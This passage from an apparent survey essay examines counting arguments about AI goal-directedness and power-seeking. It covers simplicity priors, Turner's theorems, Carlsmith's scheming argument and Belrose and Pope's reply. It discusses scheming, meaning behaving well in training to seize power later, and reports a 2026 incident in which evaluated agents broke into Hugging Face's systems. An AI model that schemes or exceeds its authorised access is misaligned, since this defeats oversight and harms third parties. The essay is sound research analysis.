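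With 40 steps instead of 20, the table would take up about 10^23 bytes. A commenter on Shah's essay argued that real agents could not run on such tables, which would be larger than the physical universe. Shah agreed with the broader point, but noted that one could still build a robot that twitches at random.

A simplicity prior assigns weights by length, as Bensinger did for plans, instead of weighting everything equally. If K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, the weight of x is proportional to 2^−K(x). Applying this prior to policies favours agents with a few simple habits. One can also apply it to goals and beliefs, and then work out the best policy for each combination. Under this prior, the dispute over whether to count policies or goals is about which of them should be simple.

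Suppose a sign in World B shows each morning what every button does that day. On three mornings the fourth button turns the light red, and the agent presses it every time. "Press the fourth button" and "keep the light red" fit this record equally well. The next morning, the sign shows that the fourth button is now the off switch and the first turns the light red. An agent with the habit of pressing the fourth button switches itself off, while an agent with the goal of keeping the light red presses the first button and stays on.

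### Chess and twitching

Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, so a table that lists a move for each would be too long to write out. "Wins at chess" is a much shorter description, since the rules fit on a few pages. It also helps with prediction, as in Turner's example of Kasparov, even from positions no one has seen before.

The twitching robot, by contrast, is simpler to describe by its behaviour. Fernandez imagines someone sending a friend a computer program that predicts what the robot will do. The program could print "twitch" over and over. Or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of everything the robot could do, and pick whatever scores highest on a utility function made to fit the twitching. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing extra. If the pattern of twitches is complicated, the first program has to be longer too, but Fernandez still expects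 it to be shorter than the second.

A short description is not enough to show that a policy has a goal. *Goals and short descriptions* observes that a policy produced by reinforcement learning can be written as a training algorithm plus a procedure that supplies the rewards, which is usually far shorter than a random table. But Shah pointed out that "always choose action A" is shorter still, and he wouldn't call that policy goal-directed. The relevant test is whether describing a policy by its goal is shorter than describing it in other ways.

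### Simple goals, simple habits and rules

In a discussion with Ngo, a defender of utility theory granted that the theory alone rules out no policy, but argued that simple beliefs combined with simple utility functions lead to very different predictions from simple policies. On this view, adding a simplicity prior turns utility theory into an empirical claim that a simple utility function, and not merely a simple policy, will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents.

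The defender argued from human behaviour that when someone faces an unusual situation and has time to think, knowing what they want and believe helps more to predict what they will do than knowing their habits. For example, a commuter who wants to get home will look for another route if their usual train is cancelled. The defender suspected that people talk about goals and beliefs, as well as habits and norms, because habits and norms alone don't predict behaviour well enough.

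This evidence is about humans, and the defender did not claim to have a proof that it extends to all capable agents. The defender agreed that the usual coherence arguments do not establish the general claim, and said that adding simplicity assumptions to them might or might not help. The defender also thought that simple policies were a good first approximation, which treats agents like any other object whose behaviour one might study. Simple goals and beliefs then handle many of the cases where that approximation fails. A better model would combine the two by treating an agent as something that learns a model of the world and uses it to improve its policy.

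Ngo agreed that simple goals and a simple picture of the world predict people's behaviour better than simple policies do. He denied that this supported utility theory, because everyday talk of goals and beliefs accounts for the same successful predictions. Everyday talk also handles rule-following better than utility theory does. Many people will not lie or steal even when doing so would bring about something they want. Like the bot with its list of sins, they are easy to describe by their rules but hard to describe by a utility function over consequences.

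The defender replied that such rules label actions as good or bad, so they are about policy, and the policy view describes them well. This answer is reasonable, but it means conceding that if a capable agent's behaviour is simplest to describe as a goal plus a few rules, we can't infer from the goal alone that it will seize resources. Similarly, we can't infer that Thorstad will rob a bank just because he has many uses for money.

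The two also disagreed about the value of formality. The defender thought that trying to make talk of goals precise leads roughly to utility theory. Ngo compared utility theory to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained action without referring to mental states. Behaviourism was more formal than everyday psychology and, in his view, less correct, though it later proved useful in reinforcement learning. He was happy for people to develop utility theory further, but thought it was highly misleading as the main way to think about AI risk.

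### The shortest prediction

Fernandez used the contrast between chess and twitching to define a criterion for goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. The criterion depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of digits, because a translator lets a program written in one language run in another. Fernandez expected most systems that meet the criterion to pursue power and survival. If we know such a system's goal better than its exact behaviour, we can best predict it by imagining what we would do with the same goal.

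His looser version requires only that an observer find it useful to treat the system as a maximiser, and it also allows models that are less accurate but save time. Shah objected that this version proves too much. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. Calling something goal-directed may only mean that we don't understand how it works.

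Fernandez answered that his definition was also meant to cover mice, which are agents but not dangerous ones. He thought a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. This doesn't fully answer Shah, since an ignorant person's best model of a laptop might describe a powerful optimiser. The strict criterion does better, because the shortest accurate predictor of a laptop depends on its circuits and software, whatever anyone believes about it.

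The strict criterion is hard to apply, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that checking a proposed AI design against the criterion requires working out how the system would behave and comparing that with the behaviour of various maximisers. Anyone who could do that could check directly whether the system would deceive people. The claim that matters most for AI is that systems more intelligent than us will usually meet the criterion, and Fernandez left his argument for it to another occasion.

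### When computing is free

If computing time costs nothing, a chess program no longer has a long description as a policy. "Search every possible continuation and play the move with the best guaranteed result" is a complete policy, and it is only slightly longer than the rules of the game. More generally, the instruction to find the best policy for a given goal and beliefs takes some fixed number of digits, c, so

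K(best policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(beliefs) + c.

Something similar holds in the other direction if goals can concern actions, because Shah's recipe turns any policy into a utility function only slightly longer than the policy. In any finite world, each prior therefore gives every policy at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other gives it, so a policy that is simple under one prior can't be arbitrarily complicated under the other. The fraction can be tiny, since a difference of 100 bits in length changes the weight by a factor of about 10^30, and the two priors may still lead to very different predictions.

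Creating a larger gap requires restricting what goals can be about or penalizing computation. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, penalized computation in her definition of *goal-directed intelligence*. Her complexity measure C adds up the length of a program and the time and memory needed to construct and run the agent. It uses the logarithms of times, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

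A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ (zeta) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a simplicity prior over possible worlds, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from it, so the definition penalizes far-fetched beliefs as well as complicated goals. g is then how much more complexity it takes to achieve something than to state it.

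Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 2,000 digits to state the aim and relevant beliefs for chess, and that the shortest program that plays as well as the one we are studying is 2,100 digits long. The program we are studying then has an intelligence of at least 100. For the twitching robot, the shortest program that twitches as well is about as long as the utility function that rewards twitching, so this function gives the robot a score of about zero.

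A critic suggested that any policy can be represented as maximising some reward function with only a small overhead in description length. Kosoy replied that even a small overhead is too much by her standard, because a policy scores well only if its description is much longer than its goal's. A goal made by copying the policy takes about as long to describe as the policy itself.

### How often would a random policy do as well?

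With the goal and beliefs fixed, Kosoy noted, her measure is essentially a statement about how rare a policy's performance is. Suppose we draw a policy π′ from some distribution ξ (xi). Then

g = −log₂ Pr[π′ does at least as well as π].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10. A comparison between goals must also subtract the length of each goal's description, or goals made to fit the behaviour will score too high.

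Kosoy later proposed using this kind of comparison to infer what a person wants from how they act. One reader worried that if a person takes more actions than the number of digits needed to describe their brain, the method might identify their goal as acting exactly as that brain would. World B illustrates when this worry is justified. Suppose an agent always presses red, and describing "always press red" takes ten digits. If ξ gives every policy equal weight, only about one in a trillion presses red 20 times in a row, which counts as 40 digits of rarity. Subtracting ten for the goal leaves 30, so the agent scores as highly capable even though all it does is press red.

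If ξ is a simplicity prior instead, "always press red" has a weight of about one in a thousand by itself. The rarity is then at most about ten binary digits, and nothing remains after subtracting the length of the goal's description. Kosoy uses such a prior, with weights of 2^−C. Her measure of goal-directedness therefore starts with a count of policies, and it gives sensible results only if simpler policies get more weight in that count.

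She also believed one could prove that intelligence is rare, in the sense that for any computable way of drawing policies at random, the probability of getting a g above a given threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises. If so, highly goal-directed policies get little weight until someone applies a test that simple policies fail. A high g doesn't imply that a policy will seek power, because a chess program can have a high g without doing anything beyond the board.

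A high score also doesn't guarantee that only one goal is plausible. Two utility functions can have the same optimal policy, and an agent that picks the best action for U behaves exactly like one that picks the worst action for −U. Kosoy's definition excludes the description in terms of −U because it measures only what a policy does well. She conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, in the sense that pursuing any one of the goals that fit an agent's behaviour would also serve the others. She later thought her formal statement was false, but that another version might work.

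### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that needs no program lengths, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a decision is more goal-directed with respect to a utility function the better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises that function.

The prediction has to allow for mistakes. For a single choice among n actions, let U(a) be the expected utility of action a. The method predicts each action with a probability p(a) proportional to e^(β·U(a)), where β (beta) sets how strongly the choice favours higher utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Among all distributions with the same average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Then

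MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)],

where the average runs over what the agent actually does. The score is how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does.

Suppose one of four buttons gives red, and U is 1 for red and 0 for anything else. An agent that always presses the red button scores 2 bits, the maximum, and one that presses buttons at random scores 0. If an agent presses red 70% of the time, the best prediction assigns a probability of 0.7 to red and 0.1 to each other button. The score is 0.7 × log₂(2.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.64 bits.

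This formula doesn't penalize complicated goals. Suppose the four buttons are four kinds of twitch and the robot always makes the same one. With a utility function that rewards that twitch, the robot scores 2 bits, as much as the agent that reliably produces red. With any utility function that concerns only the furniture in the room, all four twitches are equally good, so the best prediction is a uniform guess and the robot scores 0.

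MacDermott and colleagues can measure goal-directedness with respect to a known utility function, a class of candidate functions or a set of variables that the utility might depend on. The choice of class or variables plays the same role as simplicity does for Kosoy. If the variables include every action and observation, any policy that never acts at random can get the top score, so MEG gives no reason to favour one such policy over another. If they include only features of the outside world, high scores go to policies that reliably affect those features. MEG therefore makes the earlier question of what goals can be about more precise, but whoever uses it still has to answer that question by choosing the class or variables.

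### Does simplicity favour power-seeking?

Turner examined what happens to his theorems if reward functions come from a simplicity prior, and showed that such a prior can't entirely rule out power-seeking. A preference for short descriptions would avoid power-seeking if only unusually contrived goals led to it.

His argument uses the swap from the 2021 theorem. Take a program for a reward function that makes the option with less power best, and add an instruction that swaps the rewards of the two sets of states. The new program describes a reward function that favours power. If finding and applying the swap takes k extra digits, each power-seeking function made this way has at least 2^−k times the weight of its partner. Adding up all the pairs gives

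P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−k × P(not power-seeking).

If k were 15, power-seeking goals would have at least one 33,000th of the weight of the others. Turner first claimed that k was the same for every environment, but later corrected this because the program that searches for the swap has to include a description of the environment, which makes it longer. The guarantee is therefore weaker in more complex environments. A critic estimated that describing even a very simple environment would take well over 100 digits, which puts the guaranteed share below one part in 10^30.

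Turner's proof is compatible with power-seeking being extremely rare under a simplicity prior. He conjectured that the true share of power-seeking goals is much larger, since the proof counts only one way of producing them. Other swaps would produce more, and some power-seeking goals have short descriptions of their own.

The number of swaps doesn't settle this, because a program usually needs about log₂(N) extra bits to specify one of N swaps. Each resulting goal then has about 1/N of the weight it would otherwise have, and the N goals together have no more guaranteed weight than one goal did before. The guaranteed total would be larger only if many of the swaps had unusually short descriptions or the goals were simple for some other reason.

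In World B, the result depends heavily on description length. Suppose each goal is to finish in one particular state, and describing "red", "green" or "blue" takes three digits while "off" takes one. "Off" then has a weight of 1/2 and each colour has 1/8. After rescaling, switching off has 57% of the weight, although three of the four goals favour staying on. Swapping "off" for a colour adds two digits, so an argument like Turner's guarantees only that the colours together have at least a quarter of the weight of "off". They actually have three quarters, so the bound can be loose.

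The choice of language can have a much larger effect. Suppose we alter a programming language so that programs beginning with ten zeros run as they would have without those zeros, and all other programs output a goal of our choice. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but a random string of digits now produces our chosen goal more than 99.9% of the time. A simplicity prior can therefore make almost any goal likely. Anyone who uses one to predict power-seeking has to explain why their choice of language matches how agents acquire goals.

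Turner and colleagues also apply their theorem to distributions over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single function. In the situations the theorem covers, at least half of the rearrangements of any such distribution favour the option with more power. But rearranging a simplicity prior usually produces a distribution that no longer gives simple goals more weight, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the original prior favours that option.

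Turner's other remarks are conjectures. He told Ngo that power-seeking functions might have most of the weight under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions. For goals over action-observation histories, he expected that a simplicity prior would change the numbers but convergence would still disappear, since a short program can reward a particular action at a particular step. In the logbook dispute, the commenter thought simplicity would have more effect, because most goals that depend on a long record of actions need long descriptions. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how much weight the prior gives to short rules such as "press red every time".

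One reader of Turner's result suggested comparing power-seeking goals with goals that match what people want, a comparison that matters more for safety. Goals that match what people want may need such long descriptions that power-seeking goals outweigh them, even if power-seeking goals are rarer than harmless ones. To argue for this, the reader proposed starting with the simplest possible reward function and swapping its rewards. Turner found the conclusion plausible but pointed out that the simplest function probably gives every state the same reward. Swapping equal rewards changes nothing, so the argument would have to start from a function that rewards some states more than others.

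In 2023 Turner added a note to the post that contains the simplicity result. He stood by its narrow technical claims but called it practically irrelevant to alignment, for much the same reasons he gave in his concession to Ngo.

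## Does training draw from any of these counts?

Every count so far has used weights that somebody chose, such as equal weight for each policy or extra weight for whatever has a short description. If a company trained the same kind of system a thousand times, starting from different random numbers each time, some policies would come up more often than others. To know what to expect from training, the company would need to weight policies by those frequencies.

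Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are formulas with a great many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training often starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction improves the score on a small batch of examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Since training adjusts parameters and not policies, parameter settings are another thing to count.

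### Many settings, one behaviour

A made-up example shows how different this count can be. An alarm has two sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and it sounds if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings and w₁, w₂ and b are parameters that can each be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 27 settings. There are 16 possible behaviours, because the alarm can either sound or stay silent for each of the four combinations of readings.

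| Behaviour | Share if each behaviour counts once | Share if each setting counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | 6% | 44% |
| Always sounds | 6% | 15% |
| Each of eleven others, such as "sounds when both sensors read 1" | 6% | 4% |
| Each of three others, such as "sounds when exactly one sensor reads 1" | 6% | 0% |

The gap widens once there are examples to learn from. Suppose we keep only the settings that leave the alarm silent when both sensors read 0 and when only the first reads 1. Four behaviours fit these two examples, so a count of behaviours gives each of them a quarter. But 15 settings fit, and 12 of them produce an alarm that never sounds. Drawing settings at random therefore strongly favours silence on the readings we haven't tested, even if the owner wanted something else. For example, only one of the 15 settings makes the alarm sound whenever the second sensor reads 1.

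Real networks have far more of this duplication. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network does. These duplicates resemble the extra "off" buttons that distorted the uniform count of policies, which came only from how someone described the world. There is better reason to count the duplicates here, because training adjusts the parameters themselves.

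### A count that predicts the wrong thing

The best-known dispute about counting and training concerns *scheming*, or behaving well during training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out what he called the strict counting argument. A system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that score well, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

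In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parallel argument about memorising. A network that has learned a general rule must get new cases right, while one that has memorised its training examples can do almost anything with new cases, so there are far more networks that memorise. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

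They quantify this using an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network on 992 problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning answers to problems. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments are correct on all 992 training problems, and the fraction of those that are also correct on most of the other problems is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained on the task do generalise to problems they haven't seen.

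The formula can express bad networks, as Belrose and Pope show with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad networks lay close to the path it took through the space of parameters. Wider networks can express more bad functions, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

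Training does not draw uniformly from all the functions that fit the examples, so anyone who uses a uniform count of policies to predict what training will produce needs a further reason to connect the two.

It is less clear how many people relied on that measure. A critic of the essay called the comparison with memorising a strawman, saying that earlier arguments for scheming were about complexity and bits, not equal weight for every function. A defender of the essay pointed to Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Hubinger thought there was essentially one model with exactly the right goals built in, and compared it with the huge number of models that care about some long-term goal, whatever it is, and behave well to avoid punishment. The critic replied that Hubinger was trying, though sloppily, to count in the space of parameters. In that space "essentially one" is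 false, because many parameter settings compute the same thing. The critic thought a better version of the argument might survive this correction, but nobody in the exchange worked one out.

### Indifference, and what to be indifferent about

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They argue that it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply the principle to the angles at which a falling die might come to rest, it implies that dice will often stop balanced on a corner. It also implies that every event has a probability of one half, if the possible outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't".

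The post *counting arguments in ai safety* retells a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand that has the same lesson as the squares measured by length or by area. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a line across the circle "at random". The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint.

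One commenter accepted this but thought it changed little. The commenter argued that only a tiny fraction of the possible parameter settings of an enormous language model would yield a superintelligence, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. Making friendly ones likely would therefore require building a lot of very specific information into the weights. The post's writer agreed that this was a more reasonable place to start than some others, but answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, since most would grow into blobs of brain. Yet evolution gave legs to many intelligent animals. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours "doesn't kill us" as reliably.

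The reply seems right about selection, but it is less reassuring than it might appear. Legs are common because they were useful to the animals that had them. Whether harmlessness is useful to a system in training depends on what the training rewards and whether the people running it can tell real harmlessness from a good imitation.

Some philosophers try to defend the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to whatever is fundamental in the explanation. If X causes Y, we may spread our probability evenly over X but not over Y. This affects whether we should count goals or policies. If an AI system has a "goal slot" that a separate planning engine reads, the goal explains the behaviour, and Huemer's rule would permit a count of goals. If talk about goals is only a convenient way to group patterns of behaviour, the behaviour is more fundamental,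 and the rule would not permit a count of goals.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they argue that it wouldn't help the counting argument anyway. A system that can pursue any goal in its slot has to carry information that is useless for the goal it has, so they expect training to favour a more specialised system. They also doubt that an explicit objective would govern behaviour in the way people imagine. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the lowest. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery, because the scorer was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training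 would lead it to give such a scheme an extreme score.

That example supports their point for a scorer with narrow training, but less so for a system that understands hospitals, courts and management well enough to work out what would really prevent a lawsuit. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals plainly explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can see how the ticket will get him there. He thinks an AI system that reasons this way has goals in a fairly full sense.

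### Where did Bob eat?

Carlsmith's main reply was that he had never relied mainly on the strict argument. He prefers a "hazy" one, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this argument isn't very principled.

Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would assign a substantial probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob also went out for entertainment last week, in a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. If we had guessed by counting the options, we would have wrongly picked the cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think this should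 change our guess about dinner very much. Similarly, learning that networks generalise doesn't show that it was unreasonable to fear they would memorise, nor does it make scheming unlikely.

Another reader argued that networks avoid memorising partly because people worked hard to find techniques that prevent it. That success is therefore poor evidence about a problem researchers haven't yet solved.

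The fact that networks generalise is relevant to scheming if it reveals a bias in SGD that also affects whether training produces schemers. Carlsmith said he would welcome an argument that networks generalise because SGD favours models with some property that schemers lack, but he wanted to know what the property was. If it is behaving the same way in training and afterwards, a schemer might have it too, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If it is simplicity, schemers might even benefit, because they can make do with a very simple goal. Carlsmith thought that the extra reasoning scheming requires probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

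Belrose and Pope offer no general rule for cases like Carlsmith's examples of Bob's dinner and a murder in a town of a thousand people, where it seems sensible to spread suspicion widely. But the hazy argument gives only a starting probability, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh it.

### What training seems to sample

Some of that evidence exists for simpler systems. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* whether SGD behaves like a random draw of parameters. They trained networks on classification tasks many times from different random starts and recorded how often each function came up, where a "function" meant one complete labelling of a set of test examples. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are about 10^30 such functions. For comparison, they estimated how often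 the same function would come up among randomly drawn parameters that fit the training examples.

The two sets of frequencies matched closely across a range of networks and datasets, and both strongly favoured simple functions with few errors. The team concluded that networks generalise mainly because of how parameters map to functions, rather than because of anything special about SGD. Smaller differences depended on choices such as the learning rate. Almost no random draws would fit the training examples, so the comparison relies on a mathematical approximation instead of direct sampling.

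If that picture is roughly right, the toy alarm is a better model of training than the uniform count of policies. The picture also suggests a partial answer to the complaint that a simplicity prior can favour anything, depending on the programming language. For a network trained in this way, the network's design takes the place of the programming language, and a function is simple if a large share of the parameter settings produce it.

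In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a way to measure that share. Starting from a trained network, they estimated how much of the parameter space around it gives roughly the same behaviour. They converted the probability of randomly drawing parameters from this region into bits by taking its negative logarithm, so a behaviour with probability 2^−1000 contains 1,000 bits of information. They found that earlier methods had underestimated the size of these regions by millions of orders of magnitude, and that their own correction reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The information content of a language model rose during training. Networks that generalised badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalised well, so a random draw would be less likely to produce them.

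That last finding explains how Belrose and Pope's memorising networks can be rare in practice despite being so numerous as functions. Neither study measured how much of the space power-seeking policies occupy. An error of even a few orders of magnitude could also reverse a comparison between two kinds of policy if their regions were of similar size.

### From classifiers to agents

A classifier trains on a fixed list of examples, but in reinforcement learning the system's own actions determine what it experiences. Suppose that in World B, with its three colour buttons and its off button, the only reward is for a red light at step 20. An agent pressing buttons at random would earn it about once in 946 runs, so at first it would have almost nothing to learn from. If every red light earned a reward, it could start learning immediately. "Always press red" scores perfectly in both cases. A random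 draw from the policies that score perfectly ignores how a learner could reach each one, but that may determine which one it finds.

Developers also rarely start reinforcement learning on a large language model from random parameters. They start from a model that has already learned to predict a lot of human text, so training is more likely to reach policies near that model. In the classification experiments, the new examples resembled the old ones, but the worry about power-seeking concerns situations unlike those in training, such as a first real chance to escape control. The classifier results therefore give good reason to reject a uniform count of policies for agents too, since nothing about reinforcement learning would make training draw uniformly from policies. They are much weaker evidence about which goals or habits an agent will carry into a new situation.

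Langosco and colleagues studied a small case of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of training episodes, the problem went away.

In a later argument about counting, one participant cited the second result, noting that training didn't produce any of the astronomical number of strange policies that would have matched the few altered episodes without seeking the coin in general. An opponent replied that, under any reasonable account of what networks favour, the likely policies that score well and then do something unwanted still vastly outweigh the ones that do what he wants. The first participant asked why this reasoning didn't also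 rule out deep learning's successes. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. Unless the opponent can say what separates the failures from the successes, his claim is hard to test. The coin experiment suggests one difference, since the agent went wrong where two goals had been indistinguishable in training, and a few episodes that distinguished them were enough to correct it. Such episodes may be much harder to construct for scheming, because a schemer would try to behave well in any situation it took for a test.

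Another commenter tried to describe a count suited to trained agents. A capable network computes many predictions, some about the distant future. If a random combination of its internal signals served as its goal, that goal would probably vary mostly with long-run outcomes and would very rarely track the training reward almost perfectly. This count at least covers things the network contains. But it assumes the network has a slot for a goal, as the commenter acknowledged, and training doesn't fill any such slot by picking signals at random.

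### Does reinforcement remove strange preferences?

In 2026 the dispute resumed in the comments on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which had shown that every behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. A critic argued that this missed how coherence arguments work in practice. An agent that pays to trade in circles, the critic said, will do badly in almost any environment where its score depends on later results. Its behaviour could be explained by an enormous preference for histories with circular trades, but reinforcement learning would remove that preference. It would also remove a preference for running in circles and wasting energy.

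The critic cited an incident from that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The critic argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

A reply divided the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will show convergent instrumental goals. Shah's point was only that the argument can't skip the first claim. The reply added that training on outcomes is a perfectly good reason to believe the first claim, and that developers already train this way. But this is a premise about training, and coherence theorems don't establish it.

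The person who wrote the reply expected future powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of an airtight proof left an opening that mattered for technical work on alignment. Another participant noted that one can derive goals from "coherence" by defining it as effectively bringing about future outcomes, but that this makes the derivation partly circular.

The reply's logic is correct. As for its premise, how far reinforcement removes a preference depends on how much reward the agent loses by having it. Suppose again that World B rewards only a red light at step 20. A fondness for the off button makes the agent lose its reward, so training will tend to remove it. But about 1.2 billion sequences of colours end in red at step 20, and all of them receive the full reward. An agent that likes to alternate green and blue before step 20 loses nothing, so the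 reward does not select against that preference. The same applies to a rule against lying in an environment where lying never increases the reward. Reinforcement on outcomes therefore selects against preferences that interfere with the rewarded outcome, while the fate of other preferences depends on whatever else shapes the network.

The Hugging Face incident shows that trained agents can pursue a difficult result through many steps, which is strong evidence against the idea that such systems merely produce unconnected actions. It doesn't show what the agents ultimately cared about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Such a motive is close to what training rewards, yet it led the agents to break into another company's systems.

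### Sixty per cent of what?

METR also reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or nearly 60%, had joined the attack. These agents were copies of what one company's training had already produced, rather than a sample from the space of possible policies. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common power-seeking is in that space, and it can't test the counts in the earlier sections.

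A policy can involve chance, so the same system may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Most published rates of misbehaviour from tests in 2025 and 2026 estimate how often one trained system does a certain thing in a certain situation. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't show how other policies behave. The Hugging Face agents weren't independent runs, because they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. A few early decisions may have led to many of the others.

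How often a trained agent does something can differ greatly from the share of policies that do it. In World B, only about one policy in ten billion keeps the agent on whichever button the sign marks as dangerous, but a developer who trained an agent to do this might see it succeed in every run. Conversely, a trained system might never press a button that three quarters of all policies press.

To learn what a training method tends to produce, researchers would have to repeat the training with different random starts, and perhaps different data, and count how many of the resulting systems misbehave. This would estimate the measure that matters for prediction, at least for that method, but it would be extremely expensive for the largest models. The rate of misbehaviour in a single system is still useful to anyone deciding whether to release that system. Unlike a count of possible policies, it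 can also show that the training *can* produce the behaviour.

### What the theorems leave to be predicted

The power-seeking theorems do not cover how developers train agents, and were not meant to. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this omission "designer neutrality". The 2021 theorem assumes only that an agent has some reward function, and shows that rearranging a desirable one produces many undesirable ones. But we want to know what will happen given the choices developers make. Thorstad argues that a result that ignores those choices shows at most that developers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may well be difficult, but that needs a separate argument.

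Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is far more than a tendency to seek power. He pursues a little power himself, for example, because he hopes to be paid every month. Several of the theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall well short of disempowering humanity. He also finds it odd to credit an agent with the wisdom to defeat humanity while modelling its mind with simple reinforcement learning, and he points out that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. This last point is weaker than the others because, as Thorstad allows, a system may know what people think is wrong without caring.

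Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems, and he identifies a case in which we could predict a good deal without knowing the measure. He defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future systems have a good chance of getting it, most will be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require great sacrifices. But if they operate among many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life, we may be able to predict little about their behaviour from convergence.

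Tarsney's result concerns agents that care about outcomes. An agent might also be averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think this aversion no more likely than an attraction, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. Developers are not this ignorant, since they can train for the aversion, though they may not succeed.

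Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw. But he points out that precise probabilities may not matter much for some decisions, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to see a calculation of how likely such an agent is to try for power when it has only a small chance of success and would lose a great deal if it failed. That would require a well-founded distribution over the goals the agent might have and an estimate of how much it would lose by trying.
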